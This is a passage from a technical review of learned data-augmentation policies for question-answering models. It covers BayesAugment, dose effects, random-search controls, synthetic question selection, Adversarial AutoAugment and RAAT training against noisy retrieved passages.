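Both policies kept most of the robustness, but neither was more robust than the uniform mixture. This is unsurprising, because the reward did not measure robustness. The uniform mixture also trains on all six test perturbations in equal amounts, so it should do best when scored on the average over those six.

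A small loss on attacks may be worth accepting for better clean accuracy. BayesAugment's SQuAD policy scored 2.46 F1 points higher than the uniform mixture on clean questions. To be cautious, we use the lower attack average, which puts the policy 2.06 points behind on perturbed questions. If a fraction w of questions are perturbed, the policy and the mixture have the same expected F1 when 2.46 × (1 − w) = 2.06 × w, so w is about 0.54. With the higher attack average, w is 0.75. The learned policy is therefore better unless more than half of the questions are perturbed in these ways, which is unlikely outside a deliberate attack. It also beats unaugmented training at every value of w because it scores higher on both kinds of question.

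This is the most useful result for BayesAugment. The controller has no equivalent result, so there is no direct evidence that the policy found by reinforcement learning made the model more robust. The controller's SQuAD policy probably gives less protection, because it adds few perturbed copies and no paraphrases. It could still do well against distractors, since training with one distractor had already helped against several.

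The averages also warrant some caution, because AddSentDiverse and AddKSentDiverse largely duplicate each other and all six attacks follow the same rules as the training data.

### What the policies have in common

Both SQuAD policies use InvalidateAnswer for about half of the perturbed copies, and neither uses PerturbQuestion. One explanation is that the searches selected the perturbations with the cleanest labels and the most training value, and avoided the unreliable question paraphrases.

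Another possible explanation for the InvalidateAnswer result is that the

original training data has too few unanswerable questions, and InvalidateAnswer adds more. In SQuAD 2.0, 43,498 of the 130,319 training questions (33%) are unanswerable, compared with 50% in the official development set. The table shows the estimated effect, assuming that unanswerable questions receive perturbed copies as often as the others and remain unanswerable.

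| Training data | Share of unanswerable questions |
|---|---|
| Original SQuAD 2.0 | 33% |
| With the uniform mixture | 39% |
| With the controller's policy | 40% |
| With BayesAugment's policy, one copy per example | 51% |

BayesAugment's policy brings the balance of answerable and unanswerable questions in the training data almost exactly to that of the test set. Some of its clean score may come from this, and repeating existing unanswerable questions or adjusting how readily the model abstains might produce the same gain without any perturbations. The balance can't explain all of the gain from learned policies, because the controller's policy leaves it about where the uniform mixture does and still scores 2.64 points higher. Reporting F1 separately for answerable and unanswerable questions would show how much the balance matters.

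The other policies also have plausible explanations. Both searches favoured PerturbAnswer for NewsQA, which makes sense for a model moving from Wikipedia to journalism, where the same fact may appear in different words. Extra distractors suit TriviaQA's long documents, which may mention the answer's words in several places. But these explanations came after the results, and one could probably find a reason for almost any policy.

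A better way to learn what a perturbation contributes is to remove it and search again. Ren and colleagues did this for text classification. Removing WordNet synonyms lowered accuracy by 1.47 points on a set of film reviews but raised it by 1.27 on another sentiment dataset. Removing the insertion of informative words raised accuracy by 0.89 points on the film reviews and lowered it by 0.94 on the other dataset. Their results on such small training sets typically vary by three or four points between runs, so these differences may be noise. These results are a reason not to judge a perturbation useful or harmful by whether it appears in a winning policy.

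### How much of the gain comes from a lower dose

The controller's SQuAD policy has a dose of about 0.27, compared with 1 for the uniform mixture, so part of its advantage may come from adding fewer perturbed copies. The size of that part depends on how loss changes with dose, which no one has measured for these perturbations. The table shows what a uniform mixture at a dose of 0.27 would score on clean SQuAD questions under three assumptions.

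| If the clean loss grows with | F1 of a uniform mixture at dose 0.27 | Controller's gain explained by dose | Gain left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square root of the dose | 79.49 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| The dose | 80.05 | 1.63 | 1.01 |
| The square of the dose | 80.48 | 2.06 | 0.58 |

In the middle row, the lower dose accounts for 62% of the controller's 2.64-point advantage. The first row assumes that the first few perturbed examples cause most of the harm, so reducing the dose helps less. The last row assumes that small doses are nearly harmless. A small dose may also raise clean accuracy, and the lower dose could then account for the whole advantage.

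A later experiment in *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024) points towards that possibility. The paper retrained T5, a language model that writes out its answers, on SQuAD 1.1 with different shares of adversarial examples. Accuracy on ordinary questions improved slightly when adversarial examples made up less than 30% of the training data. Robustness against all five attack methods kept rising up to 40%, the largest share tested. The best share for accuracy on ordinary questions was therefore lower than the best share for robustness, and the paper concludes that the ratio has to be found by experiment.

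In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) report a much sharper effect. They fine-tuned ELECTRA-small (14 million parameters) on five mixtures of SQuAD and AddSent examples. If AddSent examples make up a share *a* of the training data, the dose is *a* / (1 − *a*).

| Adversarial share | Dose | EM on AddSent | EM on clean SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 53.99 | 78.16 |
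| 10% | 0.11 | 64.78 | 63.54 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 66.57 | 62.85 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 50.90 | 50.19 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 47.02 | 48.82 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 45.62 | 44.87 |

The adversarial score is highest at a dose of 0.25, which is close to the controller's 0.27 and equivalent to Wang and Bansal's 20% share. At a dose of 1, the model does worse than the unaugmented one even on AddSent. These results suggest, but do not confirm, that the uniform mixture contains too much adversarial data.

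The experiment is too doubtful to support that. The loss of nearly 15 points on clean questions at a dose of 0.11 is far more than Wang and Bansal saw at twice that dose, so something besides the dose must have changed. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report that one of their training sets has 10,570 SQuAD examples, exactly the number of questions in SQuAD 1.1's development set. The models may therefore have been trained on questions they were later tested on. That could also explain why ELECTRA-base, with 110 million parameters, gained 4.51 points on clean questions from the 20% mixture. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh attribute the gain to the larger model's capacity and call the 20% ratio optimal at both sizes, but they report no other ratio for the larger model.

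The description of BayesAugment leaves unclear how many perturbed copies its policies add, but Maharana and Bansal label its main result "1x" in a comparison of doses from 1x to 3x. This supports the reading that nearly every example gets one perturbed copy, as in the uniform mixture. If so, both methods use roughly the same dose, and BayesAugment's 2.46-point advantage on clean SQuAD questions must come from something else, such as the choice of perturbations or the extra tuning.

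The lower dose may therefore explain part of the controller's gain, but probably not BayesAugment's. The dose estimates for the controller's other policies are less certain. Its TriviaQA policy includes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, which are not permitted levels. If they should be the nearest permitted levels, each changes by 0.1, so the policy's dose of 0.83 could be off by up to 0.1.

*Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023), a survey, notes that many papers omit how many new examples they create per original, which makes their results hard to compare. *AutoAugment Is What You Need* (2024) avoids this problem by including the number of copies in its search. Its policy for text classification also has a separate label-smoothing factor for augmented examples. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the labelled answer to slightly below 1, so training pushes the model less strongly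 towards that answer. In question answering, this could limit the harm from distractors that accidentally answer the question, though the model would also learn less from good examples.

### What else could explain the results

The comparison has no random-search control. This is a serious gap because random policies had produced three-quarters of the improvement in Ren and colleagues' text-classification experiment.

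Research on images shows why adversarial policies should be compared with random ones as well as with a baseline. *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (2021) tested choosing the augmentations that are hardest for the network. Solving this objective exactly lowered test accuracy below the baseline. Moving towards milder augmentations late in training raised accuracy above the baseline, but a random policy did at least as well. *TrivialAugment* (2021) found that applying one randomly chosen augmentation to each image matched Adversarial AutoAugment, a reinforcement-learning method that uses eight times the compute in its final training.

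Random choice suits images because most small distortions leave the label intact. In reading comprehension, a random policy could draw a large share of broken paraphrases or invalidated answers. A search may therefore gain more there by avoiding bad choices, as the uniform mixture's loss on SQuAD suggests. But a person could also test each perturbation alone and exclude the worst, without searching through combinations.

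A random baseline should also have the same options as the search it is compared with. *G-Augment* (2022), on speech recognition, matched the compute but not the options. Its evolutionary search ran 2,000 trials of about ten hours each, and its random search ran 2,000 trials with equivalent compute. But the random search could vary only four strength settings of two augmentations, while the evolutionary search could combine 17 augmentations. The comparison rules out extra compute as the explanation for the evolutionary search's better result, but it doesn't show that evolution beats random choice, because the larger set of options could have made the difference.

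Another possible explanation is the extra search over training settings that Maharana and Bansal ran for their learned policies. With the noise assumed earlier, keeping the best of five runs adds about 0.6 F1 points by itself, and both policies gained less than this over unaugmented training on SQuAD. Testing on new questions removes the part of this advantage that comes from luck with the particular development questions, but some of it remains because some training runs do produce a better model. If the new settings are truly better, they might have improved the baselines too.

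The significance tests measure uncertainty over test questions only. They can show that one trained model would probably beat another on more questions of the same kind, but not that a new search would find an equally good policy, or even that the same policy would win again after retraining. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, similarly distinguish a particular trained model from the procedure that produced it. They pretrained BERT 25 times with different random starting weights and data orders. On SQuAD, the original BERT scored below these reproductions, partly because of differences in the training setup. A comparison based only on the original would have misrepresented what BERT's training procedure can do.

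Nobody appears to have replicated Maharana and Bansal's comparison independently, so all of these explanations remain open.

### A fairer test

A new experiment could separate the explanations by adding controls that each copy one feature of a learned policy.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Unaltered copies, same number as the policy adds | Extra training updates |
| Uniform mixture at the policy's dose | Fewer perturbed examples |
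| Equal shares of only the perturbations in the policy | Leaving out harmful perturbations |
| Repeated unanswerable questions, up to half of the data | A better match to the test |
| Best of 100 random policies | Trying many policies |

If a control scores as well as the learned policy, the feature it copies from the policy is enough to explain the gain. The random and learned policies must use the same search space, task model and number of updates, and all conditions should get equal tuning.

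The experiment also needs more data splits than usual. Ren and colleagues used two equal-sized validation sets during their search, one to choose each model's best checkpoint and the other to score the policy. With only one set, a policy could score well because its checkpoint happened to suit the questions used to judge it. Researchers could use a third set to choose among the best policies and save the test questions for a single final comparison.

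To measure uncertainty, one could adapt the Multi-Bootstrap, the method that Sellam and colleagues propose for comparing training procedures. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the results at hand. For augmentation policies, the steps would be:

1. Run each search several times from different random starting points, and train several models with each resulting policy.
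2. Draw a random sample of the searches with replacement, then draw from the training runs of each one.
3. Separately draw a random sample of test questions, and use it for all models.
4. Calculate the difference in mean F1 between the learned policies and a baseline.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences gives the margin of error.

Where possible, each augmented model should be paired with a model that starts from the same checkpoint and uses the same random seed, which Sellam and colleagues call a paired design. If two models' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.5 and their correlation is 0.5, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.71 for independent runs.

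A simple formula shows how many repeats are useful. Suppose there are k searches with m training runs each, the baseline has k × m runs, and the test has n questions. For independent runs, the standard error of the difference is roughly

SE = √(s²/k + 2t²/(km) + q²/n)

Here s is the standard deviation between policies from different searches, t is the standard deviation between training runs of the same policy, and q is the standard deviation across questions of the difference between two models' scores. The table uses s = t = 0.5, q = 31.6 (as in the XQuAD example), and 6,000 questions, which is about half of SQuAD 2.0's development set.

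| Searches | Training runs per search | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | ±1.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.72 | ±1.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.56 | ±1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.49 | ±1.0 |

Repeating the search reduces the error more than retraining one policy, although it takes much more compute. Under these assumptions, even a single search would be enough to detect the 2.64-point advantage over the uniform mixture on SQuAD. The 0.42-point gain over no augmentation would remain unclear however many searches were run, because the test questions alone contribute a margin of error of 0.8 points. Detecting a gain that small would take a much larger test set, or models that disagree on fewer questions.

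The final evaluation should report clean F1 and EM separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, followed by out-of-domain accuracy and results for each attack. It should include perturbed news questions, because a model that ignores distractors in Wikipedia passages may still be misled by them in news stories. At least one attack should come from outside the generators used in training. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) compares models by how often people can write questions that the models answer incorrectly, counting an error only after validation. Unlike a fixed template, people can adapt to what the model has learned. Hiring them is slow and expensive, so this test is better suited to the final two or three models than to every trial of a search.

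At 25 minutes per run, five BayesAugment searches and five random searches of 100 trials each would take about 17 days if run one after another. A hundred further runs for the other controls and the final models would add about two days. Five repeats of the controller's search, at five or six days each, would add 25 to 30 days. It therefore makes sense to start with BayesAugment and random search. If random search does as well as BayesAugment, the controller would have to beat a baseline that needs no learning.

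## Selecting single examples and adapting the choice during training

The policies that Maharana and Bansal compared give every training example the same odds of each perturbation and keep those odds until training ends. Both restrictions may waste data, because a distractor that is harmless in one passage can make a pronoun ambiguous in another, and a perturbation that helps the model a lot early in training may help little later. A program could instead evaluate examples one at a time, or change the mixture of perturbations as the task model learns.

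### A controller that reads the input

Niu and Bansal, whose controller chose perturbations for technical-support chats, also built a version that reads each chat before choosing, because some perturbations, such as dropping common verbs, can't be applied to a message that has none. They added an encoder that turns the chat into vectors the controller can use, so each chat can get its own policy.

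| Controller | Activity F1 | Entity F1 | Judges preferred it to the manual policy | Ties | Judges preferred the manual policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each chat | 7.04 | 3.90 | 50 | 13 | 37 |
| Ignores the chat | 7.02 | 4.00 | 43 | 27 | 30 |

Giving the controller the chat as input made no clear difference. The controller with this input scored 0.02 points higher on one measure and 0.10 lower on the other than the controller without it, and each had 13 more wins than losses against the manual policy. The task model made only one pass through the data, and Niu and Bansal suggest that it may need more to benefit from so many different policies.

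The reward is probably another obstacle, because the controller makes a separate choice for every chat but receives a single score for the model trained on all of them. That score carries almost no information about which choices helped. An input-aware controller for SQuAD would have the same problem. It could in principle learn not to insert a sentence about Tadakatsu just before "he arrived too late to enroll", but only from a single F1 score for about 130,000 decisions.

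### Question value estimation

A narrower task is to decide which finished examples to keep. Yue, Yao and Sun (2022), in *Synthetic Question Value Estimation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering*, trained a selector to do this. They wanted to adapt a model trained on SQuAD 1.1 to a new source with plenty of passages but only 1,000 labelled questions. A second network, the question generator, wrote more questions about the new passages, but some didn't match their answers and others were too easy to be useful.

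These examples are synthetic but not adversarial, because they were not altered to mislead a model. The experiments measured accuracy on ordinary questions from the new source, not robustness.

The selector is a BERT model that reads a question, its answer and the passage, and estimates the question's value as training data. It also receives the probabilities that an existing question-answering model gives to the start and end of the answer. Its training repeats these steps 2,000 times:

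1. The selector scores 80 synthetic questions and keeps each with a probability equal to its estimated value.
2. The task model trains on the kept questions in 20 small updates.
3. The program measures how much the task model's EM has risen on the 1,000 labelled questions. This gain is the reward.
4. REINFORCE adjusts the selector.
5. The program resets the task model to its original checkpoint.

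Yue and colleagues reset the model to make training more stable. Without the reset, a useful batch could receive a low reward just because the model had learned the same thing from earlier batches.

The selector still has to work out which of the 80 questions earned the reward. Let v be the probability of keeping a question, and suppose the selector computes v from a logit z with the logistic function, v = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). With a reward r, REINFORCE changes z in proportion to r(1 − v) if it kept the question and −rv if it dropped it. If the average reward is r₁ when it keeps the question and r₀ when it doesn't, the average change is

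v × (1 − v) × r₁ + (1 − v) × (−v) × r₀ = v(1 − v)(r₁ − r₀)

The selector learns about each question from the difference it makes to the gain, and the other 79 questions add noise. If v is 0.6 and keeping the question raises the average gain from 0.50 to 0.52 EM points, the average update is 0.24 × 0.02 = 0.0048. A single update would be 0.2 or −0.3, around 50 times larger in magnitude. The method can still work because one network scores all the questions, so its scores can draw on evidence from similar questions over 160,000 decisions.

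After training, the selector scored all the synthetic questions, and Yue and colleagues kept the top 60%. They compared the selector with two common filters. Round-trip filtering keeps a question if an existing model gives the intended answer, and likelihood filtering keeps the questions the generator rated most probable. They also trained a selector without reinforcement learning, teaching it to rank human-written questions above generated ones. The table gives F1 on four targets, including Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs.

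| Training data after SQuAD | NewsQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labelled questions | 59.8 | 68.2 | 69.2 | 62.0 |
| Those and all synthetic questions | 60.7 | 72.6 | 70.0 | 63.9 |
| With round-trip filtering | 60.8 | 71.2 | 70.5 | 64.4 |
| With likelihood filtering | 61.2 | 72.1 | 70.5 | 61.7 |
| With the ranking selector | 61.3 | 72.8 | 70.9 | 63.9 |
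| With the reinforcement-learning selector | 61.6 | 73.2 | 71.7 | 68.5 |
| Full labelled training set | 64.6 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 70.3 |

The selector trained with reinforcement learning did best on all four. It beat the better of the two filters by 0.4, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.1 points, and the ranking selector, which is the closest control for the reward, by 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 4.6 points.

Only the TriviaQA gain is large. For the other three datasets, the task model trained on the synthetic questions first and the labelled ones last, which may have reduced the differences between the filters. For TriviaQA, Yue and colleagues mixed the two sets because training on the labelled questions last had lowered performance. The baselines don't include training on a random 60% of the synthetic questions, so it is unclear how much a smaller dataset helps by itself.

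On Natural Questions, both filters did worse than no filter. One reason may be that round-trip filtering discards any question that the existing model gets wrong, and some of those questions are correct and could help the model learn. Three annotators checked 200 synthetic questions to see whether this was happening. For all three methods, 86–88% of the questions that each method kept matched their answers. The learned selector kept 59.3% of the correct, non-trivial questions, compared with 51.7% for likelihood filtering and 47.5% for round-trip filtering. It dropped "Who is the founder of CNN", which both filters kept. The percentages fit a total of 118 correct, non-trivial questions, so the selector kept nine more than likelihood filtering, too few to establish that it is better at keeping them.

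The same design could select perturbed examples, with altered copies of SQuAD questions as the candidates and a weighted average of clean and attack F1 as the reward. A mislabelled distractor would tend to lower the reward, so the selector could learn to reject faulty examples that a word-based filter misses. Yue and colleagues did not try this, and measuring such small effects reliably would take more than 1,000 reward questions.

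### Rewarding the controller for a higher loss

The selector makes its selections before the final training run begins. *Adversarial AutoAugment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead lets the controller change its policy while an image network trains. It also rewards policies that make the current network fail, whereas AutoAugment rewards those that produce an accurate network.

Let w be the network's weights and θ the controller's. The controller picks policy τ with probability p(τ; θ), and L(τ, w) is the network's average loss on training images altered by τ. The expected loss is

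J(w, θ) = Σ p(τ; θ) × L(τ, w)

where the sum runs over all policies. The network trains to lower this number and the controller to raise it, so the joint objective is

min over w, max over θ, of J(w, θ)

The controller can't follow the loss back through an operation such as "rotate", but it doesn't have to. Once τ and w are fixed, L does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities change:

∇J = Σ L(τ, w) × ∇p(τ; θ) = Σ p(τ; θ) × L(τ, w) × ∇ log p(τ; θ)

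The second step uses ∇ log p = ∇p / p. The result is the average of L × ∇ log p over the controller's choices, which is REINFORCE with the network's training loss as the reward.

In each epoch, the controller samples eight policies. The program applies each policy to every batch, and the network trains on all eight altered versions together. At the end of the epoch, the controller shifts probability towards the policies with the highest average losses. It also keeps the strength of every operation within a moderate range, which Zhang and colleagues considered necessary for training to converge.

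The network has to compute these losses anyway, so the search adds almost no computation to training. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' estimates in GPU hours for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million photographs.

| Method | Search | Final training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 15,000 | 160 | 15,160 |
| Adversarial AutoAugment | About 0 | 1,280 | 1,280 |

The adversarial method's total is about a twelfth of AutoAugment's, but its final training takes eight times as many hours because the network sees eight copies of each image. Researchers can reuse the policy that AutoAugment finds, so they spend the 15,000 search hours only once. Each network then takes 160 hours to train, compared with 1,280 for the adversarial method, so AutoAugment takes fewer hours in total if they train 14 or more networks.

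Zhang and colleagues also separated the method's effect into parts.

| Training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard alterations, one copy per image | 23.69 |
| Standard alterations, eight copies | 22.70 |
| Random policies, eight copies | 21.68 |
| Adversarial policies, eight copies | 20.60 |

Each step lowered the error by about one point, so the adversarial reward accounts for roughly a third of the total improvement. The first step also changed the learning-rate schedule. Random policies with eight copies had a lower error than the 22.37% published for AutoAugment, though AutoAugment used one copy.

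Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the policies have to adapt to the network being trained. They recorded the policies from the ResNet-50 run and replayed them while training other networks. For ResNet-200, a deeper network trained on the same photographs, the error was 20.00% with AutoAugment, 19.05% with the replayed policies and 18.68% with live adaptation, so the replayed policies kept most of the improvement over AutoAugment. On CIFAR-10 they kept much less of it, with errors of 2.68%, 2.45% and 1.90% respectively.

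### Whether the hardest augmentations work best

In *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*, Blaas, Suau and colleagues found that random augmentations were competitive with both an optimal adversarial approach and simple curricula, which order training examples from easy to hard. The min-max objective may therefore not explain Adversarial AutoAugment's success, because if finding hard examples were the reason, finding the hardest ones should have worked even better.

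Blaas and colleagues conjecture that the controller's randomness produced the improvement. An untrained controller picks almost at random and learns slowly, so the network sees a broad mixture of distortions that gets harder during training, which amounts to a mild curriculum. Zhang and colleagues' records are consistent with this. Strong distortions became more common during training, but weak ones were still a considerable share at the end.

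*TrivialAugment*, Müller and Hutter's random method, performed about as well as Adversarial AutoAugment, which supports the conjecture. With eight copies per image and a Wide-ResNet, it reached 98.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 84.62% on CIFAR-100, compared with 98.10% and 84.51% for Adversarial AutoAugment. Both differences are well within the margins of error.

The best evidence that the adversarial reward helps is the ImageNet comparison, where adversarial policies beat random ones by 1.08 points with the same number of copies. Müller and Hutter's eight-copy test covered only the two CIFAR datasets. The adversarial reward may help on larger tasks, or the random policies may have used a worse set of operations than TrivialAugment's.

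A moderate preference for hard examples seems to help with images. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation*, made four randomly altered versions of each CIFAR image and trained only on the one with the highest loss. For ImageNet, they made eight and kept four.

| Method (accuracy) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
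| RandAugment | 97.30 | 83.30 | 77.60 |
| Hardest of a few random alterations | 97.89 | 84.54 | 79.14 |
| Adversarial AutoAugment | 98.10 | 84.51 | 79.40 |

On CIFAR-10, their method needed about 1.5 times as much computation as RandAugment, while Adversarial AutoAugment needed eight times as much. Their method led RandAugment by 0.59 points there, but by only 0.45 without Mixup, an operation that blends two images and their labels. *MaxUp* (2021) also reports consistent gains over its baselines from training on the randomly altered copy of each example that has the highest loss.

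Choosing the hardest of a few random alterations is much milder than always choosing the hardest one possible. If all possible alterations are ranked from easiest (0) to hardest (1), the hardest of n random draws has an average rank of n / (n + 1). With four draws the average is 0.8, so the network mostly trains on alterations that are harder than usual but far from the worst available.

Even this mild rule can favour bad examples. As training progressed, Wu and colleagues' program chose a rotation followed by a shear less often because the network had learned to handle it. It chose other combinations more often because their loss stayed high. When the researchers trained a network on one combination at a time, the rotation and shear gave 93.41% accuracy. A combination of reduced colour depth and altered colour, which the program had chosen increasingly often, gave 89.12%.

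### What a high loss means in text

Label errors are a bigger risk in text than in images, as *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) also points out. A high loss may therefore mean that the example is difficult or that its label is wrong, and rewarding a controller for high loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

In the earlier example, the faulty distractor "Tesla moved to the town of Chicago in 1880" gave a loss of about 2.4. With the sound distractor about Tadakatsu, the task model might give Prague a probability of 0.5 for both the start and the end of the answer, and the loss would be about 1.4. A controller rewarded for high loss will favor the faulty sentence, and will favor it more as training continues, because the task model can learn to ignore the distractor about Tadakatsu, while the faulty sentence still contradicts the label.

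Choosing the hardest of several candidates makes this worse. Suppose a share b of all perturbed copies have wrong labels and these always have the highest loss. The hardest of n candidates is then mislabelled with probability 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. The second column of the table assumes b is 5%. The third uses 18.3%, the share of outputs that annotators did not accept as paraphrases in Iyyer and colleagues' study.

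| Candidates per example | Mislabelled choices if b = 5% | Mislabelled choices if b = 18.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 5% | 18% |
| 2 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 19% | 55% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |

This is a worst case, since some valid examples will have a higher loss than some broken ones. Still, picking the hardest of four, which worked well for images, could fill most of the augmented data with broken paraphrases. The problem would be much smaller for distractors with cleaner labels.

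Experiments on text classification give mixed support for training on harder examples. Wu and colleagues applied their method to film reviews, which they altered by translating them into another language and back and by two kinds of word replacement. Accuracy rose from 95.22% to 95.96%, but they did not report results for choosing at random among the same alterations. *Adversarial Word Dilution as Text Data Augmentation in Low-Resource Regime* (2023) measured how hard several kinds of augmented text were for a BERT model trained on much more data. Harder text was often associated with higher accuracy, but text from the language model GPT-2 was relatively hard and gave lower accuracy.

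Examples found by attacking a model may not be the best training data either. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), researchers trained a new model on the original data plus 179,335 successful attacks on Yelp reviews. A less computationally intensive procedure, which only approximated the attack, produced a more robust model. The researchers suspect that the reviews were too easy to attack, so the model learned little from the examples. About 26% of the examples changed only one or two words, compared with 11% for a set of news stories.

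Excluding every example with a doubtful label may not produce the best classifier. *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* cites a comparison in which randomly swapping and deleting words improved classifiers more than replacing words with synonyms, although synonyms preserve the label more reliably. It also describes a method that keeps only the altered examples that the original model classifies with maximum confidence. This made the classifier more robust to attacks but no more accurate, perhaps because it had little to learn from examples that were already easy to classify.

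*TeachAugment* (2022) offers a better way to separate hard examples from broken ones. It trains an augmentation function to produce images that have a high loss for the network being trained but a low loss for a second network, the teacher. Unrecognisable images sharply raise the teacher's loss, so the function learns to avoid producing them. For question answering, a program could rank finished candidates by the task model's loss minus the teacher's. The losses below are illustrative.

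| Inserted sentence | Task model's loss | Teacher's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 | 2.4 | 3.2 | −0.8 |

The task model's loss alone ranks the faulty sentence above the sound one, and using the difference reverses that order. This works only if the teacher itself resists distractors. A teacher trained on ordinary SQuAD would often be misled by the same sentences, as other models were with AddSent, and would reject the examples most useful for training the task model. A much larger language model would be a better teacher.

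Softer labels could limit the damage from the faulty examples that remain. *Enhancing Effectiveness and Robustness in a Low-Resource Regime via Decision-Boundary-aware Data Augmentation* (2024) generated texts that a classifier was nearly undecided about and split each label's probability between classes. The trained model was more robust to two word-swapping attacks than models trained with the other methods tested. Split labels might also suit a question whose passage contains two contradictory answers, but they would be wrong for a valid distractor, which leaves only one answer correct.

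The more basic remedy is to reward the controller on clean held-out questions, as Maharana and Bansal did, so that bad labels reduce its reward. This is harder to do during training. A program can compare eight policies by one network's loss on eight altered batches, but that network has only one held-out score at any moment. Comparing policies by that score requires a separate copy of the network for each. Online Hyper-Parameter Learning for Auto-Augmentation, an image method that Müller and Hutter describe, works this way. It trains several copies for a while under different policies, uses their held-out accuracy as the reward, and restarts all of them from the weights of the best one.

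Training eight copies this way would take about as much computation as eight ordinary training runs, compared with 100 for BayesAugment. The comparisons would have to be frequent, as in Population Based Augmentation. Two epochs of fine-tuning on 130,319 questions in batches of 32 take about 8,100 updates, so comparing the copies every 400 updates would give the controller around 20 rewards per copy, or 160 in all. That is enough to learn about a few perturbations, but probably not to tune twelve separate probabilities.

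## Choosing misleading passages for language models that answer from retrieved text

Many question-answering systems now search for passages instead of receiving one with the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program called the retriever looks for passages in a large collection such as Wikipedia, and a language model reads the best matches and writes an answer. Retrievers often return passages that don't help, so the perturbation to train against is a whole passage.

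In *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024) divide unhelpful passages into three types. They took questions from three datasets, retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each question, and kept the questions whose answers appeared in at least two passages. The table gives invented examples that apply their rules to the earlier question about Tesla. The last two columns show the F1 scores they report for two models without fine-tuning.

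| Passages the model reads | Example of the added passage | Llama 2 7B | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | None | 65.56 | 73.98 |
| With an irrelevant passage, from another question's results | How rain forms | 56.14 | 72.24 |
| With a related passage that lacks the answer | Tesla's move to New York in 1884 | 53.10 | 70.65 |
| With a false passage, made by replacing the answer in a correct one | Tesla's uncles pay for him to leave for Vienna | 51.81 | 69.00 |

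The false passages are meant to answer the question, unlike the distractors in the SQuAD work, so the model receives two contradictory answers. The passages may not contain enough information to determine which is right, so the model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining or detect signs of the substitution. A high score on false passages may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the program that made them, as it did with AddSent.

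### RAAT

Fang and colleagues' method, Retrieval-augmented Adaptive Adversarial Training (RAAT), prepares each training question with all four contexts in the table. For each context k, the program computes the average loss over the T tokens (words or word pieces) of the correct answer:

Lₖ = −(1/T) × Σₜ log P(yₜ | context k, question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

It then trains on the largest of the four losses, plus a penalty on the squared gap between the largest and the smallest:

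L_ada = L_max + 0.1 × (L_max − L_min)²

Suppose the four losses are 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6. The gap is 1.2, so L_ada = 1.6 + 0.1 × 1.44 = 1.744. Differentiating L_ada shows how strongly each loss affects the update. The next table compares these values with those from ordinary training on the average of the four losses.

| Context | Loss | Weight in ordinary training | Weight in L_ada |
|---|---|---|---|
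| Correct passage only | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.24 |
| With irrelevant passage | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| With related passage | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| With false passage | 1.6 | 0.25 | 1.24 |

The weight on the easiest context is negative because raising the smallest loss would also close the gap. The negative weight does little harm while the gap is small, since one network produces all four losses and an update that lowers the largest usually lowers the others too. But with a gap of 5, the weights would be 2 on the largest loss and −1 on the smallest. The penalty is therefore strongest when a false passage completely overrides the true one, and in those cases the passages may not show which one is right.

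RAAT also adds a small classifier that predicts which of the four contexts the model was given. The full loss is 2 × L_ada + L_cls, where L_cls is the classifier's loss. If the classifier assigns equal probability to all four contexts, L_cls is ln 4, or 1.39, and the full loss in the example is 4.87.

RAAT chooses among only four contexts, so it can compute the loss for each and train the language model to reduce the largest by ordinary gradient descent. This is not reinforcement learning, because there is no controller, reward or probability of choosing one context over another. RAAT has the same min-max objective as Adversarial AutoAugment, but uses an exact search instead of REINFORCE.

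Fang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 4,500 questions for two passes and tested it on 3,000 others. The table gives F1.

| Training | Correct passage only | With irrelevant | With related | With false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passages only | 80.31 | 79.33 | 73.26 | 73.08 | 76.50 |
| RetRobust | 80.10 | 79.25 | 74.81 | 75.46 | 77.41 |
| All four contexts, equally | 85.47 | 85.27 | 83.07 | 83.25 | 84.27 |
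| RAAT | 87.15 | 86.80 | 85.14 | 86.29 | 86.35 |
| RAAT without the classifier | 86.76 | 86.45 | 84.69 | 85.54 | 85.86 |
| RAAT without the gap penalty | 86.87 | 83.92 | 84.69 | 87.02 | 85.63 |

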